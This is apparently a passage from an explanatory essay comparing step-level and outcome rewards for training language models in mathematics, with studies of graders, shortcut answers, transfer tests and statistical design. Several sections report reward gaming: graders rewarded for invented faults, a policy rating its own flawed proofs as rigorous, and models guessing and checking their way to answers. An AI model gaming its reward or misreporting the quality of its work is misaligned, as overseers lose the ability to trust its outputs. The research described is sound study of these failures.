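This is one of the conditions under which the method should fail, according to an inequality that Fan and colleagues derive. It concerns how much a model's written thoughts reveal about which steps are right:

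information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

A is the model's uncertainty about the verdict before it writes anything, B accounts for its wrong verdicts, and C is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if we knew which steps were right. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which before it starts writing, so A is 1 bit. If 10 percent of its verdicts are wrong, B is 0.47 bits. In mathematics C might be 0.1 bits, which makes the lower bound, A − B − C, 0.43 bits. For an agent's task C might be 0.6 bits, which makes the bound negative, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

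The guarantee is weak even in mathematics. Knowing that a solution contains a mistake is already information about its steps, so a model could satisfy the inequality without knowing where the mistake is. The evidence that the models locate errors comes from the tests. Two annotators checked a sample of 60 solutions and found that one trained model had correctly identified the first error in 47, and had also explained it correctly in 38.

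Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give labels without them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging whether a solution was wrong, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for judging solutions. A version of the model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving at both tasks. Nobody has yet trained a policy against these graders, so how easily a policy could exploit them is unknown.

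### Rewarding a whole proof for its rigour

A reward for correct final answers doesn't work for proofs, because the problem often states the conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to grade entire proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap scores 0.

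The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The grader listed the faults it found in a proof and gave a score, earning more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it had invented the faults it listed.

To close it, the researchers trained another grader to check whether the faults listed by the first grader existed and justified its score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the new grader's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the new grader, so they are weaker evidence than ratings by mathematicians would be.

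The policy had to assess its own work too. It wrote a proof followed by a critique in the grader's format, and its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × critique score

The critique scores well if it predicts the grader's score and describes real faults. Assuming any faults it lists are real, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | The policy's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1.00 |
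| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Rigorous | 0.50 at most |
| Fatal error | Fatal error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Rigorous | 0 |

The reward is always higher for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it. Before this training, the policy tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

This method judges the reasoning, as a PRM does, but gives a single score for the whole proof. The policy therefore can't raise its reward by splitting steps, merging them or adding trivial ones. A proof by an unusual route can get full marks, because the grader doesn't compare it with a reference. But a long proof with one fatal gap scores 0, the same as nonsense, and the reward doesn't distinguish its good lines from its bad ones. The critique partly makes up for this, since a policy that can find the gap in its own proof can try to repair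 it.

A policy might still learn to write flawed proofs that the grader rates too highly. Shao and colleagues kept retraining the grader on the policy's new proofs. In the last two rounds, they labelled these proofs without human annotators, by collecting many critiques of each proof and keeping only the faults that repeated checks confirmed.

Mathematicians graded the model's final competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a policy trained on whole-proof scores can write valid proofs for new competition problems. Shao and colleagues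 didn't train a comparable policy on step scores, so it isn't clear whether step scores would have worked better or worse.

### Right answers reached by guessing and checking

A model rewarded or tested only on its answers can succeed without deriving them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81 percent metal. It recalled thallium sulphate, the right answer, and confirmed that the figure matched, but never checked the carbonate (87 percent) or the nitrate (77 percent) to rule them out.

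Models used such shortcuts in 8.2 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 44.1 percent (GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model) of the answers marked correct. Shortcuts were also more common on harder problems. They appeared in 2.2 percent of all solutions to textbook problems, whether right or wrong, compared with 28.3 percent for competition problems and 37.4 percent for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

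These rates depend on the judgments of a panel of language models. On 300 solutions that experts had also labelled, the panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the honest solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but about 35 percent of the solutions in this sample were shortcuts. If fewer than 30 percent were shortcuts, as may well be the case for most models' correct answers, the same error rates would produce more false alarms than misses. The panel flagged very few textbook solutions, so its error rates clearly vary, but the true figures could still be higher or lower than the reported ones.

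What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, tested numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaced the intended number theory with a search. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given number proves the answer. Knowing to search near the sixth root also takes some understanding of the problem.

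Their experiment with stricter instructions is more persuasive. The strictest prompt told the model to name its method first, banned guessing and searching, and let it say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. Across 1,008 solutions by three strong models, the share with shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent and accuracy from 41.5 to 33.3 percent. The share that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. If the models had been able to derive the answers they were guessing, this share should have risen. Instead, they gave up on 22.5 percent of the problems.

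Step-level rewards would discourage some of these shortcuts but not all. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker on 226 correct solutions and found errors in 85 percent of the shortcut solutions and 53 percent of the honest ones. A checker that rejects about half of all honest work would make a poor reward. The other 15 percent of shortcut solutions passed. A numerical search can be correct at every step and still avoid the derivation that a problem was meant to test.

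Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning with answer rewards causes this behaviour, because a lucky guess earns as much reward as a derivation and any guess is better than giving up. They didn't test this by training models, and their own figures fit it only partly. Across successive versions, the shortcut rate fell from 49.5 to 37.0 percent for GPT models and from 20.7 to 13.4 percent for Gemini. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3 to 20.4 percent, then rose to 35.2. If the conjecture is right and newer models had more training of this kind, the rates should have risen, unless developers also discouraged shortcuts.

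### Open problems in mathematics

Guessing and checking can't explain AI's results on famous open problems, because solving them requires a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all its steps were valid. OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

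This is the clearest evidence so far that AI systems can achieve far transfer. A model may already have a procedure for an exam question, but nobody had one for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and no training data could have contained the proof.

However, Alpöge did some of the transfer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

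We also can't tell from this result whether step-level rewards help. The details of Claude's training are unpublished, so we don't know how much of it rewarded steps, answers or whole proofs, or how much pretraining on mathematics contributed to the result. Even with those details, we would need a second model trained on a different reward for comparison.

Lean also blurs the distinction between outcome and step rewards. A reward for a complete Lean proof is an outcome reward, but Lean checks every inference, so the policy can earn it only if every step is valid. It would earn nothing for reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, even though the answer is correct.

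A valid proof doesn't necessarily explain why the theorem is true. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding.

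There is also a good case that novel proofs are the strongest test of understanding. A memorised method won't produce one, a lucky guess won't pass Lean, and people who understood the field well have already failed to prove the result. On this view, proving what nobody else could shows more understanding than explaining a known proof.

Tao and the other medallists are concerned with what mathematicians learn from a proof, while the case for novel proofs concerns what the prover knows, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. A new proof is strong evidence that a model can use mathematical ideas in unfamiliar settings, but weaker evidence that it knows why the argument works, since a long search checked by Lean might find a proof that neither the model nor anyone else can explain. One way to test this is to change an assumption in the theorem and ask the model, without access to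 Lean, which part of the proof would fail.

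## Testing for transfer after step-level training

Most test problems differ from the training problems only in some respects. After a model has practised one kind of equation, a test might use larger numbers, add an irrelevant sentence, or include an equation on which the practised method gives a wrong answer. Success in each case is evidence of something different.

### Nine ways for a task to be new

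Psychologists have argued for a century about whether people can apply what they learn to very different settings. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some researchers find hardly any transfer while others see it everywhere. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute much of this disagreement to studies that call different things "transfer." They list nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the original learning. The table gives the three content dimensions first, then the six context dimensions, with rough equivalents for language models in the last column.

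| Dimension | For a pupil | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | The same |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or choice of approach | The same |
| Memory demands | Whether the pupil has to recall the method unprompted | Whether the prompt contains the method |
| Knowledge domain | From algebra to physics | The same |
| Physical context | From classroom to home | No close equivalent |
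| Time | The next day or years later | Further training in between |
| Function | From exercises to shopping | From exam questions to real tasks |
| Social context | Alone or in a group | Alone or with other agents |
| Modality | From written to spoken problems | From text to images |

Barnett and Ceci conclude that it makes no sense to look for a single figure for how much far transfer occurs. A day after the 1999 lesson on the equal sign, for instance, the pupils took a test on problems with a different structure but the same subject. Most tests of language models also change the content but not the context.

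According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when someone applies a deep principle to a specific task, when the trained and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task places little demand on memory. This is some reason to expect more transfer from teaching concepts than from rewarding steps. *A Special Issue Introduction* describes near transfer as evidence of retention and far transfer as evidence of conceptual understanding. That inference is less safe for a language model, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

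### Testing how well a learner learns next

Most transfer tests give people a new problem and no help. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, call this sequestered problem solving because the people tested, like a sequestered jury, are kept from outside information. Bransford and Schwartz propose also testing preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier learning helps people learn something new when they have resources and feedback.

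In one of Bransford and Schwartz's studies, fifth graders and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group produced a workable plan. When the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and predators. Bransford and Schwartz take this as a sign that the college students' education had prepared them to learn about the problem. Better questions may well lead to faster learning, but the researchers didn't measure how quickly either group learned.

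In an experiment on teaching psychology, some students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter on the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. When the students had to predict the results of a new experiment, those who had analysed the data and heard the lecture did much better than either of the other groups. The benefit of analysing the data showed only when a lecture followed.

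The same idea could work for models. Suppose two policies each solve 20 percent of a new kind of problem without examples, but after seeing three worked examples, one solves 60 percent and the other 30. Testing them only without examples would miss this difference. Researchers should also test the model as it was before step-level training, since it may already have been good at learning from examples. Instead of showing examples, they could train each policy briefly on the new problems and compare how fast the policies improve.

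### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. If a model has memorised the published questions and answers, its accuracy should fall on the new versions. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the centre of the range for the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

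The researchers suggested that some of the test questions had leaked into training data. They also proposed that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new versions also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, and the harder arithmetic accounted for half of the significant results that remained. The other drops could still be real, because with only 100 original questions, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of 4 points, so a small drop would be easy to miss.

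Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy, of up to 65 percent, when they added a detail that looked relevant but wasn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers then put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant detail, which is close to a test of preparation for future learning. The solved versions mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

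A model that subtracts the small kiwis may be following a rule such as "if the problem gives a number, use it", or it may have misread the question. Someone who knows that word problems rarely include useless numbers could assume that Oliver threw the small ones away. The answer 185 fits both explanations, but asking the model whether small kiwis count would help tell them apart.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of irrelevant details, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent tests of other kinds give mixed results. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to deductions of fixed length. Several open models, including one with 9 billion parameters, still answered every problem correctly with all 128 rules added, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*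 (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well, but some open models scored zero when the text was distorted. Those zeros mainly reflect a failure to read the problem, so they provide little evidence about the models' mathematical ability.

These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably get most GSM-Symbolic questions right, since the best now score above 95 percent on simple questions chosen to expose models' mistakes. The broader claim that language models can't reason logically is also hard to defend after this year's computer-checked proofs.

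### Problems where the usual method fails

New numbers leave the method intact, so a well-practised procedure is enough to solve every version. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, therefore made two kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. A simple change left the original method usable. A hard change altered just as little of the text but made the original method fail. These are the percentages solved by five of their 18 models:

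| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The MetaMath row illustrates memorisation. Some of the 279 problems came from MATH's public training set and the rest from its test set. After the simple change, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3 to 7.3 percent on the training problems but rose from 5.2 to 7.8 percent on the test problems. Most of its original score therefore came from problems it had probably seen.

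In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three are sitting next to each other is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first and second presenters must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The person in the middle seat therefore has to present second, so 20 of the 720 ways to pick three people in order qualify, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

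The hard versions also need harder mathematics, so misapplied methods may not explain the whole drop in the last column. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude's to memorised methods. With so few answers, the true figure for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Claude also solved the round-table problem in half of 20 attempts, so it had no fixed misconception about it.

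Some errors counted as memorisation could also be misreading. One hard version requires the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original required all of them. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini adapted the method and did the new mathematics correctly, but then listed both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the model then doesn't need to recall a method, but it still needs to recognise whether the method applies. Including the example helped nearly all the models when the changes to the problem were simple. When the changes were hard, it corrected 24 to 40 percent of the large closed models' errors but also led them to fail problems they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. Some answers would have changed in both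 directions anyway if the models had tried again.

The researchers suspect that training on a narrow range of problems would make models worse at handling hard changes, though they didn't train any models to test this. Step-level rewards raise the same concern.

### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related ones. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions.

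The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Each could solve some version of every task, so they had the basic abilities but didn't always use them.

As with the shuffled answer options in CORE, random slips could explain much of this fall, since a model that slips on 3 percent of answers gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The test also measures visual perception along with reasoning, and 73 percent of the wrong answers were perception failures. Longer thinking helped much less with these failures than with text.

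Asking each question several times is useful in a study of step-level rewards because it shows whether training has changed what a model can do or only how reliably it does it.

### A design for comparing the training methods

Existing studies cover parts of the comparison. Uesato and colleagues trained policies with each kind of feedback and tested them on problems from another dataset. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared rewards on longer problems, and CORE compared concept-directed training with an outcome reward.

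*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares an untrained Qwen3-4B with three trained versions, using 11 benchmarks with distracting material added. The individual scores average 46.6 percent for the untrained model, 31.9 after fine-tuning, 47.7 after training with an outcome reward, and 51.0 after training with both the outcome reward and a second reward called RARE. The paper's printed averages don't match its individual scores. About half of the gain from adding RARE comes from a single benchmark. Adding distractions also doesn't test whether a model can detect when a practised method stops working.

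A fuller design might look like this. It is an illustration, and all its scores are invented. Four copies of one base model go through different training:

- no further training
- GRPO with an outcome reward
- GRPO with a step-level reward
- GRPO with an outcome reward, plus the text of a concept whenever every attempt fails

The three trained copies practise on the same equations, and each uses the same amount of computing, including the grader's, so that extra computing can't explain a difference between them. If scoring a solution's steps takes half as much computing as writing the solution, the copy with an outcome reward gets 12 attempts at a problem for every 8 that the step-level copy gets.

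All the training equations look like (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. The practised method is to set each bracket to zero, and the concept is that a product is zero only if one of its factors is. Each copy then takes four tests:

| Test | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Practised form | (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | 2 and 3 |
| Changed numbers | (x − 217)(x + 46) = 0 | 217 and −46 |
| Practised method fails | (x − 2)(x − 3) = 2 | 1 and 4 |
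| Judging unfamiliar methods | Solve (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 by dividing both sides by x − 2 | Reject, because this loses the solution 2 |

The judging test contains equal numbers of valid and invalid methods. One valid method is to multiply out the brackets and use the quadratic formula. The test leaves out the practised method for the same reason that the 1999 analysis of pupils' ratings did. The score is the percentage of valid methods accepted minus the percentage of invalid ones accepted.

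None of the copies can run code during the tests. Huang and colleagues imposed the same rule because a short program that tries every possibility solves many of their problems.

Any base model has been trained on thousands of quadratic equations, so an actual study would need an invented type of problem or a model trained from scratch, like the ones that learned about zoos.

### Two patterns of results

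Suppose that only one of the four copies, the step-level one, gets different results in the two cases. All figures are percentages except those for judging, which are differences in percentage points.

| Training | Practised form | Changed numbers | Method fails | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 50 | 41 | 22 |
| Outcome reward | 80 | 74 | 52 | 27 |
| Concept-directed | 78 | 75 | 61 | 41 |
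| Step-level reward, if it teaches a rote procedure | 88 | 81 | 42 | 23 |
| Step-level reward, if the knowledge transfers | 88 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

If the policy has learned a rote procedure, step-level training looks best on the first two tests. But on problems where the practised method fails, the policy does no better than it would with no training, and it is no better at judging other methods. Its wrong answers should show why. For example, if it usually answers "2 and 3" to (x − 2)(x − 3) = 2, it is probably still setting each bracket to zero. A policy that misread the 2 on the right as a 0 would give the same answer, so the test should require the policy to copy out the equation before solving it.

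In the transfer case, the policy also improves by 19 points where the practised method fails and by 18 on judging. The judging score matters because a policy could do well where the method fails by using a broader procedure, such as always multiplying out and applying the quadratic formula. That policy might score 60 there but only 23 on judging. This result would be poor evidence of understanding why setting the brackets to zero works, though Star might call it a step towards deep procedural knowledge.

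Comparing copies of one model also avoids a problem with MATH-Perturb. The equations in the third test are harder than the others, and some may have appeared in pretraining, but this is equally true for all four copies. Any difference between their scores on the same test must therefore come from the further training or from chance.

### Ruling out chance

The transfer case depends partly on the gap between 60 percent for the step-level reward and 52 percent for the outcome reward on the third test. If each policy answers 500 problems, the standard error of the gap is

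√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is about 2.6 times that. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would come up about once in a hundred tests. The plausible range for the true gap is still wide, from roughly 2 to 14 points.

Smaller tests are much less informative. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) compares several versions of reinforcement learning and bases its error bars on 100 problems. With 100 problems per policy, the standard error here would be about 7 points, so a gap of 8 points would be only weak evidence of a real difference.

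If both policies answer the same 500 problems, the estimate of the gap can be more precise, because only problems that exactly one policy solves affect it. Suppose the step-level policy solves 90 problems that the outcome policy misses, and the outcome policy solves 50 that the step-level policy misses. The gap is still 40 problems, or 8 percentage points, but its standard error falls to about 2.3 points.

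Building test problems from templates can increase the standard error. If the 500 problems are ten versions each of 50 templates, and a policy tends to get all versions of a template right or all of them wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than 500. If this happens with every template, the standard error is about 10 points. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this by treating each template's difficulty as a separate random quantity, which is partly why they found fewer significant changes.

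Comparing each pair of the four policies on each of the four tests also gives 24 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if all the policies were equally good. The researchers should therefore choose the main comparison in advance. Here, it is the step-level reward against the outcome reward on problems where the practised method fails.

All these calculations account for luck in the choice of test problems but not for luck in training. Reinforcement learning samples its attempts at random, and an early lucky success can push a policy towards one method. Two runs with the same reward can therefore end up with different skills, and testing one run on more problems won't reveal the difference. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training in the maze experiment, for example, the lead of swapped traces on caves shrank by a third.

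Suppose the researchers train five policies with each reward and get these scores on the third test:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level | 50 | 68 | 57 | 66 | 59 | 60 |
| Outcome | 47 | 60 | 45 | 56 | 52 | 52 |

The averages are still 60 and 52, but the standard error of the gap, calculated from the spread between runs, is now about 4.3 points. With five runs each, a gap of 8 points would occur by chance about one time in ten. With only one run per reward, researchers might have compared 68 with 45 and reported a large benefit, or compared 50 with 60 and concluded that step-level rewards do harm.
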